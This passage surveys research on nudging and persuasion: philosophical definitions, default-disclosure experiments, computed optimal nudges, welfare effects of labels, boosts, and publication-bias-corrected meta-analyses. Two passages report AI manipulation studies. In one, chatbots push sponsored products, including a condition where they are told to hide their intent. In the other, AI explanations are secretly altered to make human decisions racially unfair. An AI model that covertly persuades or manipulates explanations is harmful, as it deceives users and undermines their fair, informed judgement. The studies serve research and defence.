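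Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch contrast nudging with rational persuasion. They hold that any influence other than rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. They think Thaler and Sunstein were wrong to count public information campaigns about tax compliance or binge drinking as nudges, since these campaigns just give people facts in the hope that they will find them relevant.

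The feature values are the model parameters that facts change, so Hausman and Welch's criterion partly tracks whether a belief has changed. A shift in the starting point is the clearest case of what worries them, at least when it does not reflect a belief, because it acts before the person has considered anything. The weights are harder to classify. A doctor's argument and a well-placed poster might both raise the weight on health from 0.4 to 0.6, but only the argument would meet the criterion. The criterion depends on how the weight changed, and the fitted weight is the same in both cases.

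Neil Levy argues that nudges can give people reasons. On his account, nudges address psychological mechanisms whose function is reasoning, making considerations salient and disposing us to respond to them according to their actual strength as reasons. A label that raises the diner's attention to health from two thirds to 1 fits this account well, because it brings the effective weight of health up to its true weight.

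Parmer's counterexample is a tobacco advertisement that makes it salient that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would answer that the reasoning mechanism is misfiring. Parmer replies that we cannot say what counts as misfiring until we know much more about how the mechanism works. In the model, the advertisement gives a positive effective weight to a feature whose proper weight is zero. A direct weight shift can produce this, but Gabaix's attention factor cannot, because it can only shrink a weight. To apply Levy's criterion, we would have to compare the effective weight with the proper weight. No choice experiment can measure the proper weight, which may differ even from the weight the person endorses.

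Robert Noggle's view of salience is similar, but he uses it to say when a nudge is manipulative. He thinks it is acceptable to make a fact prominent if it is important to the decision, but manipulative to make it more prominent than its importance warrants. An example from Parmer shows that a nudge's effect depends on how the person already weighs the facts. A surgeon expects a patient with throat cancer to give too much weight to the months of tube feeding after an operation. She considers saying that four out of five such patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still suffers from it. If she is right about the patient, the more hopeful wording brings the weights closer to what they should be, so it would not be manipulative by Noggle's criterion. If the patient were already too optimistic, the same wording would move the weights further away.

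Yashar Saghai defines a nudge as an influence that makes someone more likely to do something, mainly by triggering "shallow" thinking, which is fast and takes little effort. It must also leave their options intact and be "substantially noncontrolling", meaning they can easily resist it. No single parameter measures how easily someone can resist, because that depends on what would happen if they tried to choose differently.

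In the diffusion model, longer deliberation weakens the effect of a shifted starting point but strengthens the effect of a bonus in the drift. So if people resist a nudge by thinking for longer, they can resist a shifted starting point more easily than a change in how attractive the salad seems. Hausman and Welch might lead us to expect nearly the opposite, because they find a bias that comes before deliberation the most troubling kind.

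Parmer's account builds on Saghai's and describes shallow thinking more precisely, as a disposition to decide by a simple rule, or heuristic. Such rules include taking the first option that is good enough and doing nothing if you lack the information to make an informed choice. Parmer defines a nudge as a feature of a situation that enables someone to use a rule they are disposed to use. The person may then apply the rule and act on it, or notice a reason to do something else.

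By this definition, giving people a fact or making it salient is usually not a nudge, because a fact is something a rule works on. Parmer treats the smiling and frowning faces that some utilities print on energy bills as a borderline case. The large-type health label would probably not qualify either. Parmer's account therefore excludes what the formal proposal treats as the essence of nudging.

The order in which people see options can change their choices without changing their weights, beliefs or starting point. Suppose a shopper takes the first snack that scores at least 5, and a grocer puts a snack that scores 5.5 by the entrance and one that scores 6.5 by the tills. The shopper takes the one by the entrance. Under the logistic rule, a shopper who compared the two would pick the better one 73% of the time. Of the five accounts, the closest match is the metalevel problem, in which people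 decide when to stop looking.

Parmer uses a version of this case to separate two worries that philosophers often treat as one: that the shopper reasons badly and that the grocer manipulates them. The shopper may be reasoning well. Taking the first acceptable snack is a sensible way to shop, the shopper judges what is acceptable by their own standards, and they would keep looking if they suspected that better snacks lay ahead. Parmer still thinks the grocer manipulates them, because the grocer put those snacks by the entrance for their profit margin, which is no reason for the shopper to buy them. The layout is manipulative because of how the grocer's aim relates to the shopper's interests. Two shops with the same layout and customers could differ in this respect even if every parameter of the chooser were the same.

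### Whether a nudge survives being announced

Another common suggestion is that nudging, unlike persuasion, is hidden. Luc Bovens and other critics have worried that nudges may lose much of their power if designers tell people about them. Experiments with defaults mostly do not support this worry.

In one experiment, 606 online workers imagined moving into a new apartment. For each of ten appliances, they chose between the standard version and a greener one that added between $1 and $7 to the monthly rent. Some people had to opt out of the green versions, some had to opt in, and some had no default. Before choosing, half of each group read a notice explaining that the format of a choice can influence people and how it was likely to influence them here.

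People chose 7.5 green appliances on average when green was the default, 4.1 when they had to opt in, and 4.7 with no default. The notice made no detectable difference. More than a third of those who received it could not correctly answer a question about it afterwards, but the averages were almost the same among those who could (7.3, 4.1 and 4.7). People also felt equally in control of their decisions with and without the notice. They rated their autonomy between 7.4 and 7.9 on average on a nine-point scale, and slightly higher with the green default than with the opt-in format.

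The apartment was imaginary, so people had little reason to resist. Two later experiments used defaults to steer people towards helping others, with real consequences, and again disclosure did not weaken the default. People thought worse of whoever had designed the choice if they learned about the default only after choosing, but not if they were told beforehand. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues had also found that people making hypothetical decisions about end-of-life care followed a default about as often when they knew about it as when they didn't.

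Defaults may still work when people are told about them for several reasons. A notice does not reduce the effort of changing ten settings, so it should not affect a default that works by saving effort. If people take a default as advice, a notice that the designer wants them to choose green appliances could even confirm that advice. People may also believe that defaults influence others but not themselves. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, but they show that a default does not need to be secret to work.

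These experiments are less informative about whether people can resist a nudge. Parmer notes that researchers have not directly tested whether people who see a reason to choose otherwise can interrupt the rule that a nudge makes them follow. Most people in these experiments may have had no objection to a greener kitchen. A better test would be to announce a default to people who had already said they wanted the other option, and count how many kept the default.

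### Persuasion by chatbots

Persuasion can be hidden and nudging can be open. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares nudging with persuasion in online shopping. When a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than the roughly 22% who did so with a search page. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored products, 55.5% chose one, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose one.

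The order of the products, a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, therefore had little effect on choices, while talking with the chatbot had a large effect. The chatbot was less effective when it had to hide that it was selling, perhaps because it then had fewer arguments available. People who had been talked into a product valued it at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion valued theirs. This suggests that the chatbot changed how they saw the product, but it could have done so by changing either their beliefs about it or what they looked for.

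Most experiments on AI persuasion share this limitation, because they record a single measure of agreement. The one in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) is unusually detailed. People rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages, and at the end. The amount of persuasion is

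(final rating − initial rating) × s

where s is 1 if the persuader argues for the proposition and −1 if the persuader argues against it. Suppose someone's agreement that a town should close its centre to cars rises from 40 to 55. They may have learned that closures do not hurt shops, or they may have decided that clean air matters more than convenience. The rating rises by 15 points in both cases, and following it message by message does not reveal which one happened. Slothuus's separate questions about beliefs and importance would.

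Beliefs are easier to isolate when the only question is whether something happened, because there are no decision weights to change. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system. Those whose belief fell mostly credited the facts, evidence and logic it had given them, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. These are only their own accounts of why they changed their minds, but they fit the traditional picture of persuasion.

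Changing beliefs does not always change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares eight strategies for political conversations with an AI system. Strategies that taught people more, by their own report, changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not change their behaviour more (−0.16). The strategies' effects on attitudes and on behaviour had a correlation of only 0.18, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. There is stronger evidence in the result for information, which was among the best ways to change attitudes on the issue but the worst way to get people to sign a petition.

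The weighted sum suggests one reason why facts can fail to change choices. A new belief about a feature changes an option's score by w · Δx, which is close to zero when the weight w is close to zero. Barakchian and colleagues' participants put almost no weight on health when they chose naturally, so correcting their beliefs about which foods were healthy would have changed their choices very little. Facts about a feature can affect choices only if people already care about it or something else makes them attend to it.

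Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) found a similar pattern in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. They asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote an explanation for each recommendation. Some explanations mentioned only the person's preferences. Others added facts about sustainability, either stated plainly or presented with a persuasive framing or a statement about what other people choose.

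The plain facts left choices almost unchanged, although people rated those explanations more highly. With framing, 69% chose a sustainable option, and with the social norm 67% did, both significantly more than when sustainability was not mentioned. The result held for both coffee and hotels. The framed explanations used the same sustainability facts as the plain ones, so they probably worked better by changing attention or decision weights. The social norm is harder to interpret, because what other people choose is itself a fact, and Zhao and colleagues' restaurant and insurance experiments suggest that people use it as one. Halimeh and colleagues treat nudging and persuasion as overlapping and do not try to draw a line between them. They accept that another paper might call their nudge a "persuasive cue".

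## Computing the best nudge, and whose goal it serves

With a model of the chooser, researchers can also work backwards, starting from the result they want and searching for the nudge that best produces it. Callaway and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2020. They call the result an optimal nudge, meaning the nudge, among those allowed, that scores highest on a stated goal. The method has four steps:

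1. Model the choice as a metalevel problem, in which the person decides what to think about and when to stop.
2. List the changes the designer could make, such as making certain facts easier to look up.
3. Write the goal as a formula that gives each possible change a score.
4. Search for the change with the highest score.

In the last step, the model predicts how the person would think and choose after each change, which saves the designer from testing every change on real people. The designer still needs to specify the nudge's goal exactly.

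### Three goals

Callaway and colleagues give three examples of goals. The first is to get people to take a particular action, such as registering as an organ donor. The score is then the probability that the person chooses that action, a*:

f = E[P(a* | b)]

where b stands for the person's beliefs when they stop thinking, and E means the average over all the ways their thinking might go.

Another goal is to improve the person's decision, whatever they choose. The score is the true value of the chosen option, averaged in the same way:

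f = E[U(chosen option)]

The last goal also counts the effort of deciding:

f = E[U(chosen option) − total cost of thinking]

These goals can favour different nudges. Suppose the canteen can put colour codes at only one of its two counters. As before, the code reduces the effort of checking healthiness from 0.3 points to 0.1. At the small counter, it leads 100 diners to check and switch from the pasta, worth 6.6 points to them, to the salad, worth 7.2. At the large counter, 300 diners choose between two equally tasty dishes. They check with or without the code, so it saves each of them 0.2 points of effort but does not change their orders.

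| Goal | Code at the small counter | Code at the large counter | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell as much pasta as possible | 100 fewer portions | No change | Large counter |
| Better decisions | 60 points | 0 points | Small counter |
| Better decisions, minus effort | 50 points | 60 points | Large counter |

A manager who wants to sell pasta and one who wants to make lunch easier would both put the code at the large counter, but the first would do so only because nobody learns anything about the pasta from it there.

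### Why the change needs a limit

Callaway and colleagues applied the method to nudges that make facts easier to look up. The designer can reduce the effort needed to look up each fact, but cannot increase it or push it below zero, and the reductions may not add up to more than a fixed budget. Without the budget, the best nudge would be to make every fact effortless to look up. The budget represents the limits on what a real designer can change, such as the space on a menu and the patience of diners.

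A designer who wants to sell one particular dish might not make every fact effortless to find, even if they could, because some facts would put diners off. Callaway and colleagues point out that the action goal favours making a fact easy to find if it makes the desired option look good or its rivals look bad.

### Testing optimal nudges

In their 2020 experiment, 150 online workers played a version of Mouselab, a game in which players spend points to uncover hidden information. They chose between six options, each paying a different amount depending on whether a ball drawn at random was blue, green or yellow. The screen showed how many of the 100 balls were each colour. Some of the 18 payoffs were visible, and uncovering each of the others took up to four clicks, at one point per click. Uncovering everything would have taken 36 points on average.

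The budget was 6 points. In half of the games, a program spent it on the reductions that scored highest on decision quality minus effort, assuming that players follow the meta-greedy rule. In the other half, it picked three payoffs at random and made each 2 points cheaper. There are about 100,000 ways to divide six whole points among 18 payoffs, so the program considered only equal splits among one, two, three or six of them.

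| Average points per game | Random reductions | Optimal reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the chosen option | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Better choices accounted for 7.6 of the 8.1 points gained, and spending fewer points on searching accounted for the rest. An option picked at random would have earned a little over 75 points, so the optimal reductions raised the benefit of choosing carefully rather than at random from about 10 points to about 17.

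The program had access to every hidden payoff, which few real designers have, so it could find the best option and lower the cost of seeing the facts in its favour. The random cost reductions used none of this information, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from modelling the player and how much from having the payoffs.

A later test, for *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, helps separate the two. It used the game in which players choose a basket of prizes, with five baskets and five types of prize. Six of the 25 cells were uncovered at the start, and players could uncover more for 2 points each. Cherep and colleagues report that three of the six cells were always chosen at random. The other three were chosen at random in ten of each player's games, had the most extreme values in another ten, and were chosen by the model in the remaining ten.

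Players earned an average of 162.7 points with random cells, 169.8 with extreme cells and 174.5 with the model's cells. Finding the extreme cells, like finding the model's cells, requires knowing the hidden values, but it does not require a model of the player. Extreme cells achieved about 60% of the model's improvement over random cells, so the remaining 4.7 points are a better estimate of what the model of the player adds than the full 11.8-point improvement.

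In both games, the designer also knew how much each payoff or prize was worth to the player, because the experimenters had set the values. A designer who knew all this could simply tell people which option was best. Optimal nudges would be more useful to a designer who knows the facts but is less sure what each person wants, a case neither experiment tested.

### One method, opposite goals

The search works the same way whether or not the goal is good for the chooser. Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin, two of the researchers behind the diabetes experiment, demonstrated this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They studied people making judgements with the help of an AI system, which gave a prediction and an explanation of how much each piece of information contributed to it.

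They collected decisions from 272 people across four tasks and trained a model to predict how people respond to an AI's predictions and explanations. The model was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used the model to alter the explanations but not the predictions. Another 1,189 people each made 15 judgements with either a standard explanation or an altered one.

Li and Yin altered the explanations for two purposes. One was to make decisions unfair, for example by making people more likely to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often people wrongly answered yes, or wrongly answered no. The other purpose was to make decisions more accurate, by steering people towards an answer that combined the AI's prediction with unaided human judgement.

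| Task | Accuracy of the AI | Explanations altered to make decisions unfair | Explanations altered to make decisions accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | Weak evidence of less fair decisions | No significant change |

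The toxicity task left little room for improvement, because people were already right more than 80% of the time with standard explanations.

People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whatever the purpose of the alterations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But the ratings test this only indirectly, and each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had no comparison.

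These results support Callaway and colleagues' view that a simplified model of the chooser can be enough, since a model that was wrong about a quarter of the time still improved decisions in three of the four tasks. But a model accurate enough to help people can also be used to mislead them, so Li and Yin argue for protecting the data such models learn from, which record how people respond to AI systems.

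### Which weights are the person's own

Even a well-meaning designer has to know U, the true value of each option to the person, because both goals that involve better decisions depend on it. In the canteen, that means knowing the diner's true weights, but the weights researchers estimate from choices depend on how they present the choice.

If we apply the weights from Barakchian and colleagues' experiment to the canteen's dishes, people's natural weights make the pasta win by 3.7 points, and the weights they showed after the health cue make the salad win by 3.3. So the best nudge for the same person could promote either dish, depending on which weights the designer treats as real, and collecting more choices would not settle which to use.

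Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, but this method fails when presentation changes the choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out how much we can still learn about preferences in such cases. They define a "frame" as any feature of a choice, such as a default, that affects what people pick but not what they prefer. Their main assumption is that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option.

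In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Suppose the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Then 40% of customers would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, the share who prefer to share their data is

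40 / (40 + 35) = 53%

The company can calculate this even though it sees each customer choose only once and cannot tell who is consistent. The customers who follow the default might want either option, so between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share.

Enrolment in the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied rose from 49% to 86%. The same calculation implies that 78% of consistent employees there wanted to join. Among all employees, the share could be anywhere from 49% to 86%. These estimates are rough because they treat employees hired in different years as alike.

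To narrow the range, researchers need to know how people who follow the default differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing default-followers with consistent choosers who are similar in other ways, such as age or income. They also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. In their analysis of pension data, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol, so Goldin and Reck conclude that most employees probably wanted to be in the plan. Employees who were likely to leave within two years were more likely to prefer staying out.

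If some people react against defaults, choices can be much more misleading about preferences. Suppose 30% of diners always order pasta, 10% always order salad, 30% order whatever the default is, and 30% order whatever it is not. Then 60% of diners order pasta under either default. But if everyone in the last two groups prefers salad, 70% of diners prefer salad.

Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choices reveal preferences, but they accept that this assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. For example, a diner who never thinks about health might order the pasta whichever dish is the default. By their method, this diner prefers pasta, but if the diner's true weights are 0.6 each, the salad is better.

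Designers could instead trust a detailed model of how people choose and use it to calculate what people want. For example, they could use a resource-rational model to estimate the diner's true weights. Goldin and Reck object that several models often fit the same choices but imply different preferences, as happens when researchers try to separate a low weight from a lack of attention. Sometimes even the correct model is not enough. If a shopper always takes the first acceptable snack, their choices won't show which of two acceptable snacks they like more, however the shop is arranged.

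### Who responds to the nudge

Knowing what most people want is still not enough to tell whether a nudge helps them, because it may affect the wrong people. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, describe a shopper who buys a product if

v + γ + τ > p

where v is what the product is really worth to them, γ is how much they overestimate it, τ is the nudge's effect on what they would pay, and p is the price. All of these except the price vary from person to person.

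Suppose two people are considering a $3 sugary drink. One ignores health, and the other gives it a lot of attention and already chooses well.

| | Inattentive shopper | Health-conscious shopper |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the drink | $2 | $4 |
| Overestimate | $2 | $0 |
| Effect of a warning label | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Without the label | Buys, and is $1 worse off | Buys, and is $1 better off |
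| With the label | Buys, and is $1 worse off | Does not buy, and gains nothing |

On average, these shoppers overvalue the drink by $1, and the label lowers what they would pay by $1. Sales halve, so the label would look successful in a trial that measured only sales. But it does not help the inattentive shopper, and it stops the health-conscious one from buying a drink they were right to buy. The label corrects the average error but makes the individual errors more unequal. The inattentive shopper overvalued the drink by $2 and now overvalues it by $1.50, while the health-conscious shopper valued it correctly and now undervalues it by $1.50.

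The spread of errors matters even more if the government can also tax the drink. A tax raises the price for everyone by the same amount, so a well-chosen tax can correct the average error. A label's average effect then adds no benefit, and the label helps only if it makes people's errors more alike.

Allcott and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. In one, people compared a car that got 23 miles per gallon with one that got 30, and said how much more they would pay to lease one than the other. The researchers knew how much each person drove, so they could calculate what the difference in fuel economy was really worth to that person. In the other, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. The researchers had to estimate people's errors in this experiment from surveys of nutrition knowledge and self-control, which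 required stronger assumptions. Participants stated what they would pay before and after seeing a label, while a control group saw no label.

Every label reduced average demand for the less efficient car or the sugary drink, but the effects varied widely between people. The standard deviation of the effects was three times the average for the car labels and twice the average for the drink labels. If the effects followed a bell curve, the labels would have pushed more than 30% of people in the wrong direction. The effects of the car labels were unrelated to the size of people's initial errors, and the drink labels had the most effect on people who were making smaller errors.

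The researchers then estimated total surplus, which adds up the gains to buyers, sellers and everyone else, including the effects of carbon emissions and healthcare costs. Without a tax, the drink labels raised total surplus slightly and the car labels lowered it slightly, but with the best possible tax, both kinds of label lowered it. They also estimated that graphic health warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than an enlarged nutrition label did, but produced less surplus because people responded to them less evenly. People also found the graphic warnings very unpleasant, and the surplus figures do not include this.

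Allcott and colleagues do not expect these exact numbers to hold outside their experiments, because participants were not leasing real cars, but their argument still applies to optimal nudging. If a designer's model represents only an average chooser, the nudge chosen with it can improve decisions on average while making many people's decisions worse. This problem did not arise with the optimal reductions in the Mouselab game because every player had the same payoffs.

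Better targeting can increase the welfare gains from a nudge. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of other households. The reports raised welfare overall, but the usual way of evaluating them ignores their costs to recipients, and so might overstate the gains by $620 million. Sending the reports only to households chosen by an algorithm would double the gains.

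### Teaching people instead of nudging them

A designer can also teach people a lasting skill that helps them choose better on their own. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call this a boost, and argue against treating all policy based on behavioural science as nudging. Learning the skill takes effort, but people can then use it in any similar choice. For example, a diner who learns to judge healthiness from a list of ingredients can do so anywhere, whereas a colour code helps only in the canteen that uses it.

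Callaway and colleagues left boosts out of their 2020 method, but the same mathematics can produce them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a metalevel model to find the best way to plan a route, then taught it to people. Players moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting rewards, and could pay to see the rewards before moving. The largest gains and losses were at the final destinations, so the best strategy was to look there first. After each look, a computer tutor told players whether they had chosen well and made them wait if they had not.

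On later problems without the tutor, these players achieved 94% of the possible improvement over random moves. Players who had practised without feedback achieved 77%, and players whose feedback covered only their moves achieved 74%. The training also helped with a harder task with five steps and a different story, where trained players scored 75% and the others about 57%. The benefit was still there a day later. The experiments are limited evidence that people would keep the skill and use it in everyday planning, because the tasks all rewarded looking at the end first and a day is a short time.

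Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost*, ask whether policymakers would choose to teach people even if teaching were free. In their model, a policymaker can do nothing, nudge a person, or teach the person, which permanently removes their bias. Each side scores 1 when the person does what that side wants and −1 otherwise.

The main example is a diner who needs a light meal on 80% of days and a large one on the rest. The diner eats whatever the cafeteria's layout encourages, believing that they pick a cafeteria that suits their needs 90% of the time. They actually do so, and therefore eat the right meal, only 60% of the time. If the policymaker gives every cafeteria a healthy layout, the diner always eats a light meal, which is right 80% of the time. Teaching the diner the true odds instead gives the same result, because the diner then decides always to eat a light meal.

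When the two sides want the same thing, nudging can work as well as teaching. This changes if they sometimes disagree and the choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose they agree on nine days out of ten. A policymaker who nudges gets their way on all ten days, while one who teaches the diner gets their way on only nine. Teaching also removes the bias that the nudge depends on, so the policymaker can switch from nudging to teaching but not back. Hertwig and Ryall prove that if nudges work in every situation and the two sides disagree in some situations but not others, the policymaker will never teach, even on days when both sides want the same thing and teaching would serve them equally well.

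The result changes if nudges fail in some situations where the two sides agree. The policymaker then has to teach to get the outcome both want, and will do so if those situations matter enough to the policymaker or if the policymaker cares little enough about the future. Hertwig and Ryall suggest, loosely, that an elected official who fears losing office might therefore be more willing to teach.

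The model assumes that teaching is free, instant and permanent. Real teaching takes time and money, which gives policymakers a further reason to avoid it. But assuming otherwise may make boosts look better for the public than they are, since a lesson that people forget or never finish might help them less than a good default. The model also assumes that people never learn from their mistakes.

Thaler and Sunstein accept that some nudgers will have bad motives, and rely on people's freedom to opt out, openness and democratic checks as safeguards. Hertwig and Ryall reply that voters may have the same biases nudges exploit. The diner in their example also does not know that the layout is steering them, and so has no reason to opt out.

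Another way to keep the goal with the chooser is to let people nudge themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose that people learn enough about nudges to arrange their own homes and offices, for instance to help with self-control. Callaway and colleagues point out that an explicit goal formula would let people control how a system nudges them. A diner could set a canteen's ordering app to list the healthiest dishes first. The diner may weight taste and health differently when setting the app on Sunday evening than when ordering lunch on Monday. The setting does not reveal which weights are the true ones, but it leaves that decision to the diner.

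## Whether the models predict effects outside the laboratory

A designer who computes the best nudge relies on a model to predict how people will respond. These models have passed some tests in laboratories and online games, where people have little else to do. Field trials are a harder test because they measure how large the effects of nudges are, and how widely they vary, when people are busy with other things.

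### The average effect of a nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 450 estimates from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups' averages divided by the outcome's standard deviation. The average d was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For a yes-or-no choice, multiplying d by about 1.8 gives a change in log-odds, so a d of 0.43 equals about 0.78 points in the canteen diner's scores. That would raise the salad's share from 45% to 64%.

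Small studies in this collection tended to report larger effects than big ones. This happens when researchers and journals don't publish small studies that find no effect, which is called publication bias. Mertens and colleagues calculated that correcting for moderate bias would lower the average effect to 0.31 and correcting for severe bias would lower it to 0.03, but they thought their data only partly supported the severe case.

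Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They combined several methods of correcting for it, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The table shows their average d for each type of nudge. Where a study reported several estimates, the last column uses only the most precise one.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates |
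|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of their paper is stronger than some of these results justify. In the last column, the data favour an average effect above zero over no average effect by about three to one, both for all nudges together and for structure nudges. For information nudges, the data favour no average effect by more than ten to one in both corrected columns. Maier and colleagues also found that effects vary in nearly every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

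In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They concluded that researchers barely know when nudges work, apart from a few cases such as defaults.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the main corrections for assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a bell curve centred near zero fits only if researchers obtained many negative results and left them unpublished. The same data could come from a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

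According to the same critique, even in the corrected models, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average d of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But the positive half of any wide bell curve centred on zero has a large average. A designer who cannot tell in advance whether a new nudge will work in the intended direction should still expect the overall average effect.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure effects. The largest effect in the collection, a d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who finished their main course all got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. It is also doubtful that a bigger portion counts as a nudge, since it changes the option itself.

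Newer syntheses show the same gap between raw and corrected averages. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, who combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. Their average d was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after one correction and 0.004 after another. The latter adjusts for the larger effects in small studies and may overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

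Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, offers another check because it limits their freedom to pick the analysis that looks best. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an uncorrected average d of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies, about half the figure Mertens and colleagues found. Researchers may still have left some failed studies unpublished.

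### Trials at scale

Researchers can avoid publication bias if they can see every trial, published or not. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. One works with the federal government and the other mostly with cities. After excluding defaults and financial incentives, they compared the remaining 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals that met the same conditions.

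| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The journal effect is six times as large in percentage points, partly because the starting rates differ. On the logistic scale, the journal nudges add about 0.41 to a score, roughly four times the nudge units' effect of about 0.10. The nudge units' effect is equivalent to a d of about 0.05, close to the corrected averages.

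Small trials and selective publication can explain the rest. The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for a typical journal trial. Its result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant result in the expected direction is at least three times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had only a 10% chance of reaching a journal. Correcting for this cuts the journal average to 3.2 points, with a margin of error that includes 1.4.

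Academic researchers also used different nudges. They more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. Adjusting for such differences closes about two thirds of the gap. This explanation overlaps with the first, because face-to-face trials tend to be small. Academic involvement made no difference, since the federal trials that university researchers helped to run had an average effect of 1.0 point.

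Journal averages can also depend heavily on single studies. Removing one study lowers the journal average from 8.7 points to 6.4. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages often include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable.

DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, because the units could rarely change defaults and an agency can test several nudges and adopt the best one. Rewording a letter or email that an agency was already going to send costs almost nothing, so even 1.4 points can be worthwhile.

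### What the averages hide

A rise from 17.2% to 18.6% could mean that a nudge gave everyone a small push of 0.10 points, or that it gave one person in nine a push of 0.7 points, as large as the one in the canteen, and had no effect on anyone else. In the second case, an agency that could identify the responsive people could nudge them and look for something else that works on the rest.

According to the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues, 95% of nudges are expected to have a d between −0.92 and 1.08 after allowing for publication bias. In the canteen, an effect in that range would change a salad share of 45% to anywhere from 13% to 85%. Effects vary even for defaults, the most reliable kind of nudge. One default study, repeated with 11 groups of participants, had a significant effect in 10 of them, with d ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. In a meta-analysis of defaults, 17% of studies found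 no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of what the designers intended.

Under these models, the variation could have several causes, including how strongly people already prefer one option. A nudge changes fewer choices among people with a clear preference, and in the attention and metalevel models a label can have no effect on some of them.

*Nudgeability* supports this prediction more firmly than any other. The review concludes that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want, whereas telling them about the nudge or changing how carefully they think makes little difference. This evidence cannot distinguish between the accounts, because all of them predict weaker effects on people with strong preferences. They differ on whether the effect shrinks gradually or vanishes, and testing that requires measuring the strength of each person's preference, which few researchers do. An earlier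 review found that researchers had explored why a nudge worked or where it stopped working in only 24% of 422 interventions.

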